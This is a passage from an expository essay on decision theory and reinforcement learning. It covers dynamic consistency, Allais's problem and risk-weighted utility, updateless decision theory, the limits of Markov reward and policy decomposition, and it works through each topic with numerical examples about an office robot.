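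The comparison is less helpful to Pollock's planetary rover, because a simulation needs a model of the world and the rover doesn't know what it will encounter. The battery rule "covers" a sandstorm only in that a rover following it would carry on through the storm. A short universal plan is always available, but if its author never thought of sandstorms, it won't handle them any better than a local plan that doesn't mention them.

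### Small worlds and the grand world

Nobody can consider everything, so people make decisions using simplified descriptions of the world. Savage called such a description a small world, in contrast to the grand world, which includes everything that matters to the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an outcome must strictly describe the agent's entire world, but people usually leave out whatever the decision won't change. The small-world outcome "the copy is delivered" therefore stands for many grand-world outcomes, some better than others.

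A choice in the small world can therefore go wrong. Suppose there is a 40% chance of a power cut. During a power cut nobody can use a screen, so a paper copy is worth 20. Otherwise it is worth 5. Its average value is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 5 = 11. The robot can reach office 1 by a lift, which subtracts 2 from the payoff and works only if there is power, or office 2 by a long ramp, which subtracts 7 and is always open.

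| | Small world (a copy is always worth 11) | Grand world |
|---|---|---|
| Lift to office 1 | 0.6 × 11 − 2 = 4.6 | 0.6 × 5 − 2 = 1 |
| Ramp to office 2 | 11 − 7 = 4 | 11 − 7 = 4 |

The robot chooses office 1 in the small world, but it should choose office 2 in the grand world, because the lift delivers the copy only when the copy is least useful.

To see when the two worlds agree, let u(o) be the value the robot gives to outcome o in the small world, and let u(o|s) be the outcome's average value in the grand world when the small-world state is s. If an act leads to outcome o_s in state s, and the agent's choice doesn't affect the state, its values in the two worlds are

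Σ prob(s) × u(o_s) and Σ prob(s) × u(o_s|s).

These are equal for every act if u(o|s) = u(o) for every outcome and state, which means that an agent who knows the outcome learns nothing more about how good it is by learning the state. The order of the acts also stays the same if a state makes every outcome better or worse by the same amount, because this changes the value of every act equally.

An agent can satisfy all the axioms inside its small world and still appear to have the wrong probabilities. Delivering a copy only during a power cut is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8 to the robot, and delivering one only when there is power is worth 0.6 × 5 = 3. Someone who assumed that a copy is always worth the same would conclude that the robot gives a power cut a probability of 8/11, or 73%, when it actually gives it 40%.

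The condition also applies to later choices, because an outcome stands partly for the choices that follow it. With the charger next to office 2, "copy delivered to office 1" has to be worth 12, its value when followed by the best continuation, and "copy delivered to office 2" has to be worth 14. With these values, the robot can choose the right office without considering its battery. But it can only get the values by solving the larger problem or from someone who has already solved it.

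### Whether the agent keeps to its policy

Choosing a policy doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. An agent is dynamically consistent if, at each later step, it still prefers to continue the plan it chose at the start. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, doesn't count a change of plan as inconsistent if it results from new information or an involuntary error. A policy already specifies a response to each event the agent has foreseen, so carrying out that response isn't a change of plan.

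An expected-utility maximiser with fixed utilities and probabilities normally passes this test. If chance will send it down one of several branches, the expected value of its policy is

EV(policy) = Σ prob(branch) × EV(what the policy does in that branch).

If the agent could do better by changing what it does in a branch that has some chance of occurring, the same change would improve the whole policy. So the best policy already contains the best continuation in every such branch. This argument assumes that what happens in one branch doesn't depend on what the agent would have done in another.

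Changing tastes are the most familiar reason for abandoning a plan. Lotito gives the example of someone whose first choice is to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, but who would rather abstain than become an addict. Once addicted, this person prefers to keep taking the drug. But an agent can be inconsistent even if its tastes never change, as a problem published by the economist Maurice Allais in 1953 shows.

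### A tree built from Allais's problem

An agent draws one of 100 tickets. If it draws one of the first 89, it receives $1 million immediately. If it draws one of the other 11, it has to choose between

- A: $1 million for certain;
- B: a 10/11 chance of $5 million, and otherwise nothing.

An agent that plans to choose A is certain of $1 million. An agent that plans to choose B has an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Now suppose that the 89% chance of $1 million that both plans share becomes an 89% chance of nothing. Planning A then gives an 11% chance of $1 million, and planning B gives a 10% chance of $5 million.

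Most people prefer the certain million in the first version and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. No expected-utility maximiser can have both preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × u($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × u($5 million), and the second requires it to be less.

The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows both. It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak discusses an agent called Rhoda, who uses r(p) = p² and so gives little weight to unlikely improvements. Suppose Rhoda's utilities are 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million.

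| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| As a plan, if the 89 tickets pay $1 million | 1 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| As a plan, if the 89 tickets pay nothing | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 | 0.10² × 2 = 0.02 |
| By itself, once Rhoda reaches the choice | 1 | (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 |

In the first version, Rhoda plans to choose A, but if she draws one of the 11 tickets and considers only what lies ahead, she prefers B. She always knew that she might draw one of those tickets, so drawing one doesn't justify changing her mind. In the second version, her plan and her later preference agree.

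Now add an earlier decision to the first version, along the lines of a problem that Buchak takes from the philosopher Rachael Briggs. Before the draw, Rhoda can sign a contract for A or for B, or she can wait. If she waits, she receives a small bonus worth 0.005 whatever happens. What she does depends on how she handles choices over time:

- A naive chooser takes whatever looks best at each moment and ignores what she will do later.
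- A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and considers only the plans that she will actually carry out.
- A resolute chooser picks the best plan at the start and sticks to it.

| Kind of chooser | What Rhoda does | Value to her at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Takes the bonus intending to choose A, then chooses B | 0.9951 |
| Sophisticated | Foresees that she would switch to B, so gives up the bonus and signs for A | 1 |
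| Resolute | Takes the bonus and chooses A | 1.005 |

A trader can also exploit naive Rhoda. If she starts with a contract for B, she will pay 0.004 before the draw to exchange it for A. If she then draws one of the 11 tickets, she will pay another 0.004 to switch back to B. Whatever she draws, she ends up with less than if she had kept B.

The forum post *On The Independence Axiom* claims that sophisticated choosers are also immune to money pumps. Sophisticated Rhoda avoids this series of trades, but she gives up 0.005 to bind herself to A when she could have waited, chosen A and kept the bonus. On a common definition, she has been money-pumped, because she paid for something she could have had for free.

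Briggs uses a case like this to argue that sophisticated choice is irrational for Rhoda, because she ends up with a dominated result. Buchak replies that taking the bonus and then choosing A was never one of her options. At the start, she can decide only whether to wait, and if she waits, her later self will choose B. On this view, an agent is a series of momentary selves who can influence one another but can't choose for one another. Similarly, two people may each do the best they can given what the other does and still end up with a result that is worse for both. If an agent is instead a single decision-maker that exists over time, Buchak thinks resolute choice is more natural, and a resolute Rhoda keeps the bonus.

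For a machine, the answer may depend partly on its design. A program that stores its policy and looks up the next action resembles the single decision-maker, while one that plans from scratch at every step resembles the series of selves.

### Hammond's argument for independence

The economist Peter Hammond argued in 1988 that Rhoda's preferences are the problem, however she handles her choices. His argument, which Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, restates and extends, has roughly this form:

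1. When an agent reaches a choice, its decision should depend only on what lies ahead.
2. The agent should carry out the plan that it judged best at the start.
3. By the first principle, an agent that would choose A over B after one draw would do so after any draw that leads to the same choice, whatever the other tickets would have paid.
4. By the second, it must then rank the plan to choose A above the plan to choose B, whatever the other tickets pay.

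The last step is the independence axiom, with the other tickets as the third lottery. Rhoda faces the same choice in both versions of the tree, so by the first principle she must choose the same option in both. But her best plan is to choose A in the first version and B in the second, so she must depart from it in one of them.

Decision theorists call the first principle consequentialism, which is different from the moral theory of that name. In the 2022 version, Hammond considers every finite decision tree in which each chance branch has a positive probability. He proves that an agent can avoid predictably regrettable results in all of them if and only if its preferences are complete, transitive and independent, and satisfy a version of Savage's sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two acts have the same results outside some event, the preference between them should depend only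 on their results within it. If the agent's preferences also satisfy continuity and some further conditions, they can be represented by expected utility.

Savage had the usual preferences in Allais's problem and changed them when he saw that they broke his own principle. Hammond quotes an example that Savage used to explain why. A man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. But he realises that if he already owned the car, he wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio.

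This is a clear mistake, because in both cases the man is choosing between a car with a radio and the same car without one and $93.85 more in the bank. Rhoda doesn't make that mistake, because her two plans in the first version give different overall chances from her two plans in the second, so she isn't ranking the same pair of whole plans in two ways. The car example is therefore a good argument for comparing whole plans but a weaker one for independence.

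Hammond's argument also leaves the office robot's reversal untouched, because independence restricts how an agent ranks mixtures of plans, not mergers.

Hammond also acknowledges that, in practice, even a rational agent has to use a bounded decision tree, so events outside the tree may lead to regrets that the agent couldn't have predicted. He leaves extending the theory to such cases for later work.

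### What might have been

The economist Mark Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen reject the first principle, that a choice should depend only on what lies ahead. They keep the requirement that agents follow their best plan.

Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) argues that an agent whose preferences violate independence cares about a risky plan as a whole, so it makes no sense for the agent to start treating one part as if the rest had never existed. The agent has already borne the other risks, even though they came to nothing.

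*Why you must maximize expected utility* gives the example of a parent who has one old car and two children. The parent doesn't mind which child gets the car, but would rather toss a coin than simply pick one. This preference violates independence, which implies that a mixture of two equally good options is no better than either. Suppose the coin favours the younger child. A parent who considered only what lay ahead would still prefer tossing a coin to handing over the car, and so would keep tossing. A sensible parent stops after one toss because the older child has already had a chance.

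Rhoda can treat her 89 tickets the same way. When she reaches the choice, she still compares the complete plans. In the first version they are worth 1 and 0.9901, so she prefers A. In the second they are worth 0.0121 and 0.02, so she prefers B. Her choice now depends on what the tickets she didn't draw would have paid, and she has no reason to depart from her plan. Grant, Roorda and Yang (2022), in *The ‘Sure-Thing Principle’ and the Optimality of Consistent Plans*, turn this into a general rule. To compare two options after some event, the agent compares two complete plans that differ only in which of those options they contain. Under this rule, an agent that has chosen the best plan will always want to continue it.

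McClennen reaches the same behaviour through resolute choice. As Lotito describes it, a resolute agent may have to choose something that it disprefers at that moment. Resolute Rhoda might prefer B, at 1.65 to 1, and still choose A because she has already decided to, while Machina's version of her prefers A when she reaches the choice. The usual objection to resolute choice is that it is hard to see what reason she has to act against her present preference, when the tickets she didn't draw can no longer pay her anything.

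*Why you must maximize expected utility* gives a different answer to the parent example. If the parent cares about tossing a coin, then "the younger child gets the car after a coin toss" is a different outcome from "the younger child gets the car because I said so", and the preference doesn't violate independence. This seems right for the parent. But if we can always redescribe the outcomes, no behaviour violates independence, just as no behaviour was incoherent when outcomes were whole trajectories.

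Giving up independence also makes good policies harder to find. An agent that satisfies independence can improve each branch separately. If ten branches each contain a yes-or-no choice, it has to evaluate only 20 options instead of 2^10 = 1,024 policies. Without independence, an agent that improves one branch at a time can get stuck on a worse policy. Grant and colleagues describe an investor who will choose between a wind farm and a small nuclear reactor after an election. Suppose she values the plan "wind farm whoever wins" at 10, "reactor whoever wins" at 12, and either mixed plan at 5. If she starts with the wind farm plan, changing her choice for just one election result lowers the value to 5, so she has no reason to make that change. She will follow her plan consistently but miss the better one. The truck driver who changed one plan at a time got stuck in the same way.

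Grant and colleagues prove that a weaker condition than Savage's is enough to prevent this. Under *decomposability*, if replacing one option with another is no improvement in either branch alone, replacing it in both is no improvement either. An agent can satisfy this condition even if the better choice after a Republican victory depends on what it would have done after a Democratic one. Buchak accepts that parts of a plan lack stable values on her theory. She considers this a practical disadvantage, but thinks Rhoda can still simplify her decisions in natural ways.

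### Updateless decision theory

An agent that maximises expected utility can face a similar conflict if what happens in one branch depends on what it would do in another. In a standard example, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once the agent sees tails, paying just loses $100.

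Under updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, the agent pays. It ranks policies using the probabilities it had before making any observations, then does what the best policy prescribes for what it has observed. It still responds to evidence, because a policy can prescribe different actions for different observations. But it has no separate ranking of later acts that could conflict with its ranking of policies.

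This resembles resolute choice, but the conflict has a different source. Rhoda's branches interact because of her attitude to risk, whereas the predictor makes the branches interact in the world, even for an agent that values every dollar equally. Plans that an agent carries out together can interact in the same two ways, as the examples of the square-root agent and the charger showed.

*On The Independence Axiom* cites updateless decision theory as evidence that the most stable agents may violate independence. This seems too strong, because an updateless agent can rank its policies by expected utility, and its preferences over policies then satisfy the axiom. It does give up the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen.

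Under the theory, the agent's choices depend heavily on its initial beliefs. In the coin example, paying is the better policy if the agent initially thought there was more than a 1% chance that the predictor would really have handed over the $10,000. A swindler with a plausible story might exploit that. It is also unclear which beliefs should count as initial for a machine that has been learning for years. However, the agent only has to work out which action the best policy assigns to its present observation, not write out a universal plan. In the coin example, that means comparing two policies.

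Ranking complete policies and choosing the best first step can also give different answers. Schwarz's *A plan you shouldn't follow (even if you think you will)* describes two doors. The left door leads to a box containing $7. The right door leads to a black box and a white box, and the visitor may take only one. A psychologist has worked out which of these the visitor would take, and has put $10 in that box and nothing in the other. The visitor plans to go left and does not know which box they would have taken on the right.

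If the visitor treats the contents of the boxes as already fixed, "go right and take the black box" has an even chance of $10 or nothing, so it is worth $5. The same is true of the white box, so the best complete plan is to go left for $7. But if the visitor went right without deciding on a box, they would almost certainly take the one with $10 in it. The local plan "go right" is therefore worth about $10, even though each complete plan that contains it is worth only $5. Valuing a subplan by the best complete plan that contains it gives the wrong answer here.

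Schwarz calls the case bizarre and points out that the problem would disappear if the visitor could also consider unspecific plans. An updateless agent would also go right, but for a different reason. It would assume that the psychologist's prediction matches whatever policy it has, so it would value "go right and take the black box" at $10.

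## Representing preferences over policies by reward

An agent usually has far too many policies to list in order of preference. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error, the ranking usually comes from a much smaller set of numbers called rewards. A robot with 24 states and five actions needs only 24 × 5 = 120 rewards, one for each action in each state. But some rankings of policies don't correspond to any set of rewards.

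### The Markov decision process

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) defines a Markov decision process by its states, actions, the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state, a reward for each such move, the probability of starting in each state, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1). A reward that arrives after t steps counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one. "Markov" means that the probabilities and rewards depend on the present state, not on how the agent reached it.

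The return of a trajectory is the sum of its discounted rewards, and the value of a policy is its expected return. Suppose office 1 is two steps away and office 2 is four steps away, and the office robot receives a reward of −1 for each step and then 12 for handing over the copy. Without discounting, the two deliveries are worth 10 and 8, as before. With γ = 0.9, the delivery to office 1 is worth −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 12 = 7.82, and the delivery to office 2 is worth 4.43.

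There is another way to write a policy's value, which Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use in their proofs:

V(π) = Σ R(s, a) × ρ(s, a).

Here R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and ρ(s, a) is the expected number of times that policy π takes a in s, with later times discounted. The policy determines ρ but can't change R.

### Rewards, trajectory utilities and orders of policies

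A Markov reward is the most restrictive of three ways to rank policies. For example, if an agent's utility is the square root of its total earnings, a first payment of 100 adds 10 to its utility, but a second adds only √200 − √100 ≈ 4.14. If the state doesn't record what the agent has already earned, a Markov reward has to give both payments the same number.

A utility function over whole trajectories avoids this restriction. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out that any such function can be turned into step-by-step rewards. The reward for a step is the utility of the history including that step, minus the utility of the history before it. The rewards for the two payments are then 10 and 4.14. But in general the agent needs a complete memory of its past to calculate these rewards. The square-root agent needs only a running total, and the method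 in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) can add such a total, called a stock, to the state.

An arbitrary ordering of policies is more general still. An agent might want to spread its visits evenly over the available states. *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) represents such a preference with a utility function over how often a policy visits each state and takes each action. Ordinary reward is the special case in which this function is linear. Suppose a robot tosses a coin at the start and then stays in room 1 or room 2 forever. On average it divides its time equally, so it satisfies the preference for even visits better than a robot that always chooses room 1 or one that always chooses room 2. No expected utility over trajectories can rank the coin toss above both alternatives, because the toss's expected utility is the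 average of theirs.

### Two lights that should match

Suppose the robot passes through two offices every evening and sets the light in each to amber (a) or blue (b). Its choices don't affect its route. Its owner doesn't mind which colour it uses as long as the lights match. She therefore ranks the policies aa and bb above both mixed policies, ab and ba.

The robot visits each office equally often under every policy. If w1 and w2 are the discounted numbers of visits, the policy that sets colour x in office 1 and colour y in office 2 has the value

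V(xy) = w1 × R(1, x) + w2 × R(2, y).

It follows that

V(aa) + V(bb) = w1 × [R(1, a) + R(1, b)] + w2 × [R(2, a) + R(2, b)] = V(ab) + V(ba).

If aa and bb were both worth more than ab and ba, the left side would be greater than the right, so no reward can produce the owner's ranking. For example, if the agent visits each office once, the reward could be 3 for amber in office 1, 2 for amber in office 2 and 0 for blue. Then aa is worth 5, but bb is worth 0, which is less than the mixed policies' 3 and 2.

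Abel and colleagues use the reverse of this case, in which the two mixed policies are the acceptable ones. They also mention a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction. No Markov reward ranks the four policies "always left", "always right", "always up" and "always down" above all the others.

In these cases, preferences are not separable across the parts of a policy. The owner's preference about the light in office 1 depends on the light in office 2. But when the robot visits the same states whatever its policy, a sum of rewards from those states makes the preference about what it does in one state independent of what it does in the others. The investor who valued both unmixed plans above both mixed ones also had a non-separable preference.

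The robot's preference between office 1 and office 2 also reversed when the only charger was next to office 2, but a reward can represent that preference. The robot's state when it decides whether to recharge depends on where it delivered the copy. A reward can therefore assign different numbers to recharging from office 1 and recharging from office 2, which allows the four combinations to have any values. An agent with a Markov reward can reverse its preference when plans are merged, as long as the state includes whatever the reversal depends on.

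The same idea solves the problem with the lights. If the state in office 2 also records the colour in office 1, the robot can get a reward of 1 for a match. But this requires more states. With ten lights and arbitrary preferences over their combinations, the robot may need to distinguish 2^9 = 512 earlier settings when it reaches the last office.

### How often reward fails

Without such a memory, no reward can represent the owner's ranking, even if the robot's choice of colour affects where it goes next. By a standard theorem, a policy that isn't the best can be changed in a single state without lowering its value from the start, and repeating such changes leads to the best policy. Changing bb in one state always gives a mixed policy, so if bb isn't the best policy, some mixed policy is at least as good. If aa and bb tie for best, at least one mixed policy ties with them.

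An agent with a Markov reward can therefore improve its policy one state at a time without getting stuck the way the investor did. The reward makes the search for a better policy easier partly because it can't represent the preferences that left her stuck.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a reward that ranks a chosen set of acceptable policies above the rest, or showing that there is none. The method compares the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them in a single state. They tested it on random sets of policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, reward could express only some of the sets, and the proportion fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The tasks were artificial, so the proportions don't indicate how often reward fails for goals that people have.

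They prove that, for some pairs of environment and task, no Markov reward can express the task. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) informally restates this result as the claim that every finite environment has such a task, which is too strong. An environment with one state and two actions has only two deterministic policies, and a reward can rank either above the other or make them equal.

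Another failure is that reward has to give the same value to policies that differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Bowling and colleagues accept this because the policies produce the same histories, but it would matter to an agent that cared about what it would have done in other circumstances.

### Axioms for a Markov reward

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that all goals can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling and colleagues work out what conditions preferences must meet for this to be true. They start with preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories (finite sequences of observations and actions). If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function over histories, and therefore a reward that may depend on the whole past.

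For a Markov reward they add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let A and B be two possible continuations and t a single step that comes before them. In terms of utility, the axiom requires

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)],

where γ(t) is between 0 and 1 and may differ from step to step. If A is better than B by 6 and γ(t) is 0.5, A must still be better by 3 after t.

The axiom can also be stated without utilities. For example, when γ(t) is 1, the agent must be indifferent between an even chance of "t, then A" or B and an even chance of "t, then B" or A, so it doesn't matter to the agent whether t comes before A or B.

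Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward r represents them through the equation

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h),

where h is any history. An earlier step can reduce or remove the difference between two continuations, but it can't reverse their order. The owner of the lights breaks this axiom because she prefers amber in office 2 after amber in office 1, but blue after blue. The axiom makes the future separable from the past, so an agent can choose its next action without remembering how it reached its present state.

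Recent work relaxes this requirement. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) allows the ranking of continuations to depend on the past but still requires dynamic consistency. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) gives conditions for Bellman's principle, according to which the rest of an optimal policy is optimal from the state the agent has reached.

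A limit on risk can break the original four axioms. Suppose a fast delivery is worth 10 and causes 0.10 breakages on average, while a slow one is worth 6 and causes 0.02. If the robot may cause at most 0.05 expected breakages, it has to choose the slow delivery. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot makes a delivery. Planning the fast one is then worth 5 on average, with 0.05 expected breakages, and planning the slow one is worth 3, with 0.01. Both plans are within the limit, so the robot chooses the fast one because it is worth more. Mixing both options with the same chance of doing nothing has reversed the robot's preference, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and show that constraints can violate continuity too.

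Merging plans can also reverse the order of preference under a limit of this kind. Suppose the robot may cause up to 0.12 expected breakages. If delivery is its only task, it prefers the fast delivery to the slow one. But suppose it is also going to run an errand that is unrelated to the delivery, except that the errand's 0.05 expected breakages count towards the same limit. The fast delivery would then bring the total to 0.15, so the robot has to choose the slow one.

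### When there is a best policy but no reward

An agent can have a best policy without having a reward. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023) study agents with finitely many observations and actions and a fixed number of steps. They call a policy optimal only if it is at least as good as every other policy from every history the agent could reach.

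They show that complete and transitive preferences aren't enough to guarantee such a policy. Rhoda's preferences meet both conditions, but when the other 89 tickets paid $1 million, she ranked no policy best both before the draw and when she reached the choice.

An optimal policy always exists if the preferences also satisfy consistency, which means that if B is at least as good as A, then mixing both with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, leaves B at least as good as A. The agent can find such a policy by working backwards from the last step. Full independence also requires that mixing never turn a strict preference into indifference.

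Suppose a robot compares safe plans by their expected value, but once there is any chance of fire, it considers only how likely the fire is. It prefers a safe plan worth 10 to one worth 8. If both are mixed with the same chance of fire, it is indifferent between them. Its preferences are consistent, so it has an optimal policy, but no reward function can represent them, even one that depends on the whole history.

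Preferences that break only the continuity axiom are easier to represent. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends a theorem Melvin Hausner published in 1954. A list of rewards in order of priority replaces the single reward, and the agent considers the second only if two policies tie on the first. A robot that puts safety first and deliveries second would give up any number of deliveries to reduce the chance of an accident from 1.1% to 1%.

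Besides completeness, transitivity and independence, Shakerinava and colleagues' theorem requires memorylessness, meaning that a past event must not change how the agent ranks possible futures unless it makes the agent indifferent between all of them. They report that optimal policies for prioritised rewards keep many convenient properties of optimal policies for ordinary rewards, unlike optimal policies for constrained problems.

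The second priority may rarely matter, because two estimates of safety will hardly ever be exactly equal. A robot could ignore small differences, but its preferences might then form a cycle. Suppose plans A, B and C are 99%, 98.5% and 98% safe and make 1, 2 and 3 deliveries, and the robot ignores differences of up to 0.6 percentage points. It prefers B to A and C to B, but A to C. Comparing every plan with the safest one available avoids the cycle. The robot then chooses B when all three plans are available, but switches to C if A is withdrawn, even though it would not have chosen A.

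### Learning parts of a policy separately

Even when a single reward ranks every policy, finding the best one may take too long, so designers often divide the problem into parts. This is safe if the parts are independent. Suppose one program controls two robots in separate buildings, neither robot affects the other's surroundings, and the total reward is the sum of their rewards. The best joint policy then consists of the best policy for each robot, and its value is the sum of those two policies' values.

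Two errands for one robot don't meet these conditions, because it can do only one at a time and each errand affects where the robot starts the next. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) observes that, for large problems with few rewarded states, nobody knows a general way to optimise the parts separately and add their values to get the true value of the whole.

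Abel and Ho give the example of a rat that can reach a big piece of cheese by two routes, one passing a small piece on the left and the other a small piece on the right. A rat that averages the two routes walks straight ahead and gets neither small piece. If the big piece is worth 10 and the small ones 2 each, this rat gets 10, while a rat that plans from the start to collect all three could get 14, minus a penalty for the longer walk.

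Adding a reward for a subgoal can also go wrong. A robot that gets 1 for every step towards the charger, but loses nothing for stepping away, can collect rewards forever by walking back and forth. Andrew Ng and colleagues found in 1999 how to prevent this. The designer assigns a number Φ to each state and adds γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(present state) to the reward for each move, where γ is the discount factor. Without discounting (γ = 1), the extra rewards for any round trip add up to 0. With γ below 1, their discounted sum over an endless trajectory is −Φ(starting state), whatever the robot does. The extra rewards therefore change the value of every policy by the same amount and leave the ranking of policies unchanged.

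### Recursive and hierarchical optimality

Thomas Dietterich, who developed a method for learning hierarchies of tasks, distinguished two standards for a policy made of parts. A policy is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is the best for that subtask, given the policies for the smaller tasks inside it. It is hierarchically optimal if the whole policy is the best that the hierarchy allows.

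Suppose a robot has to leave a room and deliver a copy, and each step costs 1.

| Exit | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the delivery | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door A | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| Door B | 3 | 3 | 6 |

If the robot learns "leave the room" as a separate task, it chooses door A. The resulting policy is recursively optimal but takes nine steps. A hierarchically optimal policy uses door B and takes six. Neither standard guarantees the best possible policy, since the hierarchy may not include a quicker way, such as passing the copy through a hatch.

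The designer can correct the subtask's reward by subtracting 7 for leaving through door A and 3 for leaving through door B. But someone has to solve the rest of the problem first to find these numbers. The corrected subtask is also less reusable, because a delivery on the other side of the building would need different numbers. The uncorrected policy can be used for any destination, but it chooses a door independently of the rest of the journey.

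### Q-decomposition

Designers can also divide an agent by its goals. In 2003, Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars proposed Q-decomposition, in which each part of the agent has its own reward and reports a Q-value for every action. A Q-value is the part's expected total reward if the agent takes that action now. An arbitrator adds up the Q-values for each action and picks the action with the highest sum.

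Suppose one part of the robot values deliveries and another values battery charge. The robot can run an errand immediately for 7 units of delivery reward, or it can go to a junction, where it must choose between a delivery worth 5 and a recharge worth 5.

| Action | Delivery part's report | Battery part's report | Sum | What the robot actually gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the errand now | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
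| Go to the junction | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

If the parts learn separately, each assumes that it will decide what happens at the junction, so both report 5. The arbitrator sends the robot to the junction, where it can satisfy only one of them. For a fixed policy π, the values V_j(π) of the parts do add up to the total value. But their best values may not, because each part may be imagining a different policy:

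Σ max V_j(π) ≥ max Σ V_j(π),

where the sums run over the parts and each maximum is taken over policies. The left side is 10 at the junction and the right side is 5.

In Russell and Zimdars's solution, each part learns how much reward it gets under the policy the whole agent actually follows. If the robot would recharge at the junction, the delivery part reports 0 and the battery part 5, and the arbitrator correctly runs the errand. They showed that agents trained this way can reach the best overall policy. The parts can keep separate rewards, but predicting any one part's reward requires information about what the others will make the robot do.

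### Combining learned skills

Learned skills can be combined exactly under stronger conditions. Abel and Ho describe work by Geraud Nangue Tasse and colleagues on combining goals with "and", "or" and "not". In that work, a skill stores a value for every place where the agent could finish, not only the best one.

Suppose a robot is in the south-west room of a building with four rooms. Each move to a neighbouring room gives a reward of −1, and finishing in a correct room gives a reward of 10. The robot has learned to reach either northern room and to reach either eastern room, and now has to reach a room that is both northern and eastern.

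| Final room | "North" skill | "East" skill | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| North-west | 9 | −1 | −1 |
| North-east | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| South-east | −1 | 9 | −1 |
| South-west | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot takes the lower value for each room and then picks the highest result, so it goes to the north-east room without further training. If each skill had stored only its best value, both values would have been 9, although the correct room is worth 8. The robot can describe all 16 possible sets of correct rooms, including the empty set, by combining these two skills with "and", "or" and "not".

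However, "north and east" refers to one room that meets both descriptions, not to a merged plan to visit a northern room and then an eastern one. The method therefore doesn't solve the problem of delivering a copy and recharging, where the value of each errand depends on the route between them.

### Planning with partial orders over goals

Some planners need no numerical rewards at all, only a partial order, which ranks some pairs of outcomes and leaves others unranked. One way to write such an order is a conditional preference network, a format that Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed. It consists of rules that each concern one question and hold when everything else stays the same. For the robot with the charger next to office 2, the rules might be:

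- Recharging is better than not recharging.
- Office 2 is better if the robot recharges, and office 1 is better if it doesn't.
- Collecting the post is better than leaving it.

The second rule expresses the reversal directly. The planner considers recharging before the offices, because the better office depends on the battery. For each choice, it tries the preferred option first and checks whether any plan can achieve all the options selected so far. In 2005, Ronen Brafman and Yuri Chernyavsky built a planner that works this way. The first complete plan this search finds is undominated, meaning the rules rank no other achievable plan above it.

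There may be several undominated plans. Suppose the robot has time either to recharge and go to office 2, or to recharge, go to office 1 and collect the post. The rules don't rank the better office against the post, so a planner will choose the first plan if it considers the office first and the second if it considers the post first. By the earlier figures, the plans are worth 14 and 12 + 4 = 16, but the rules contain no information about how much each outcome is worth.

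When results are uncertain, a planner can compare policies by the probabilities of their outcomes. Suppose that achieving both a delivery and a recharge is better than achieving only one, that achieving only one is better than achieving neither, and that a delivery alone isn't ranked against a recharge alone. One policy is then at least as good as another if it gives at least as high a chance of each of the following: both, a delivery, a recharge, and at least one of the two. For example, a policy that always delivers and recharges half the time is better than one that does both half the time and neither otherwise.

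To find an undominated policy, the planner can give each of these four chances a positive weight and maximise the weighted sum. If every weight is 1, this is equivalent to maximising expected utility when achieving both goals is worth 4, either alone is worth 2 and neither is worth 0. Raising the weight for "both" to 3 makes achieving both worth 6, more than the sum of the separate values. Both utility functions fit the same partial order, but the planner is indifferent between a guaranteed delivery and an even chance of both or neither under the first, and prefers the gamble under the second.
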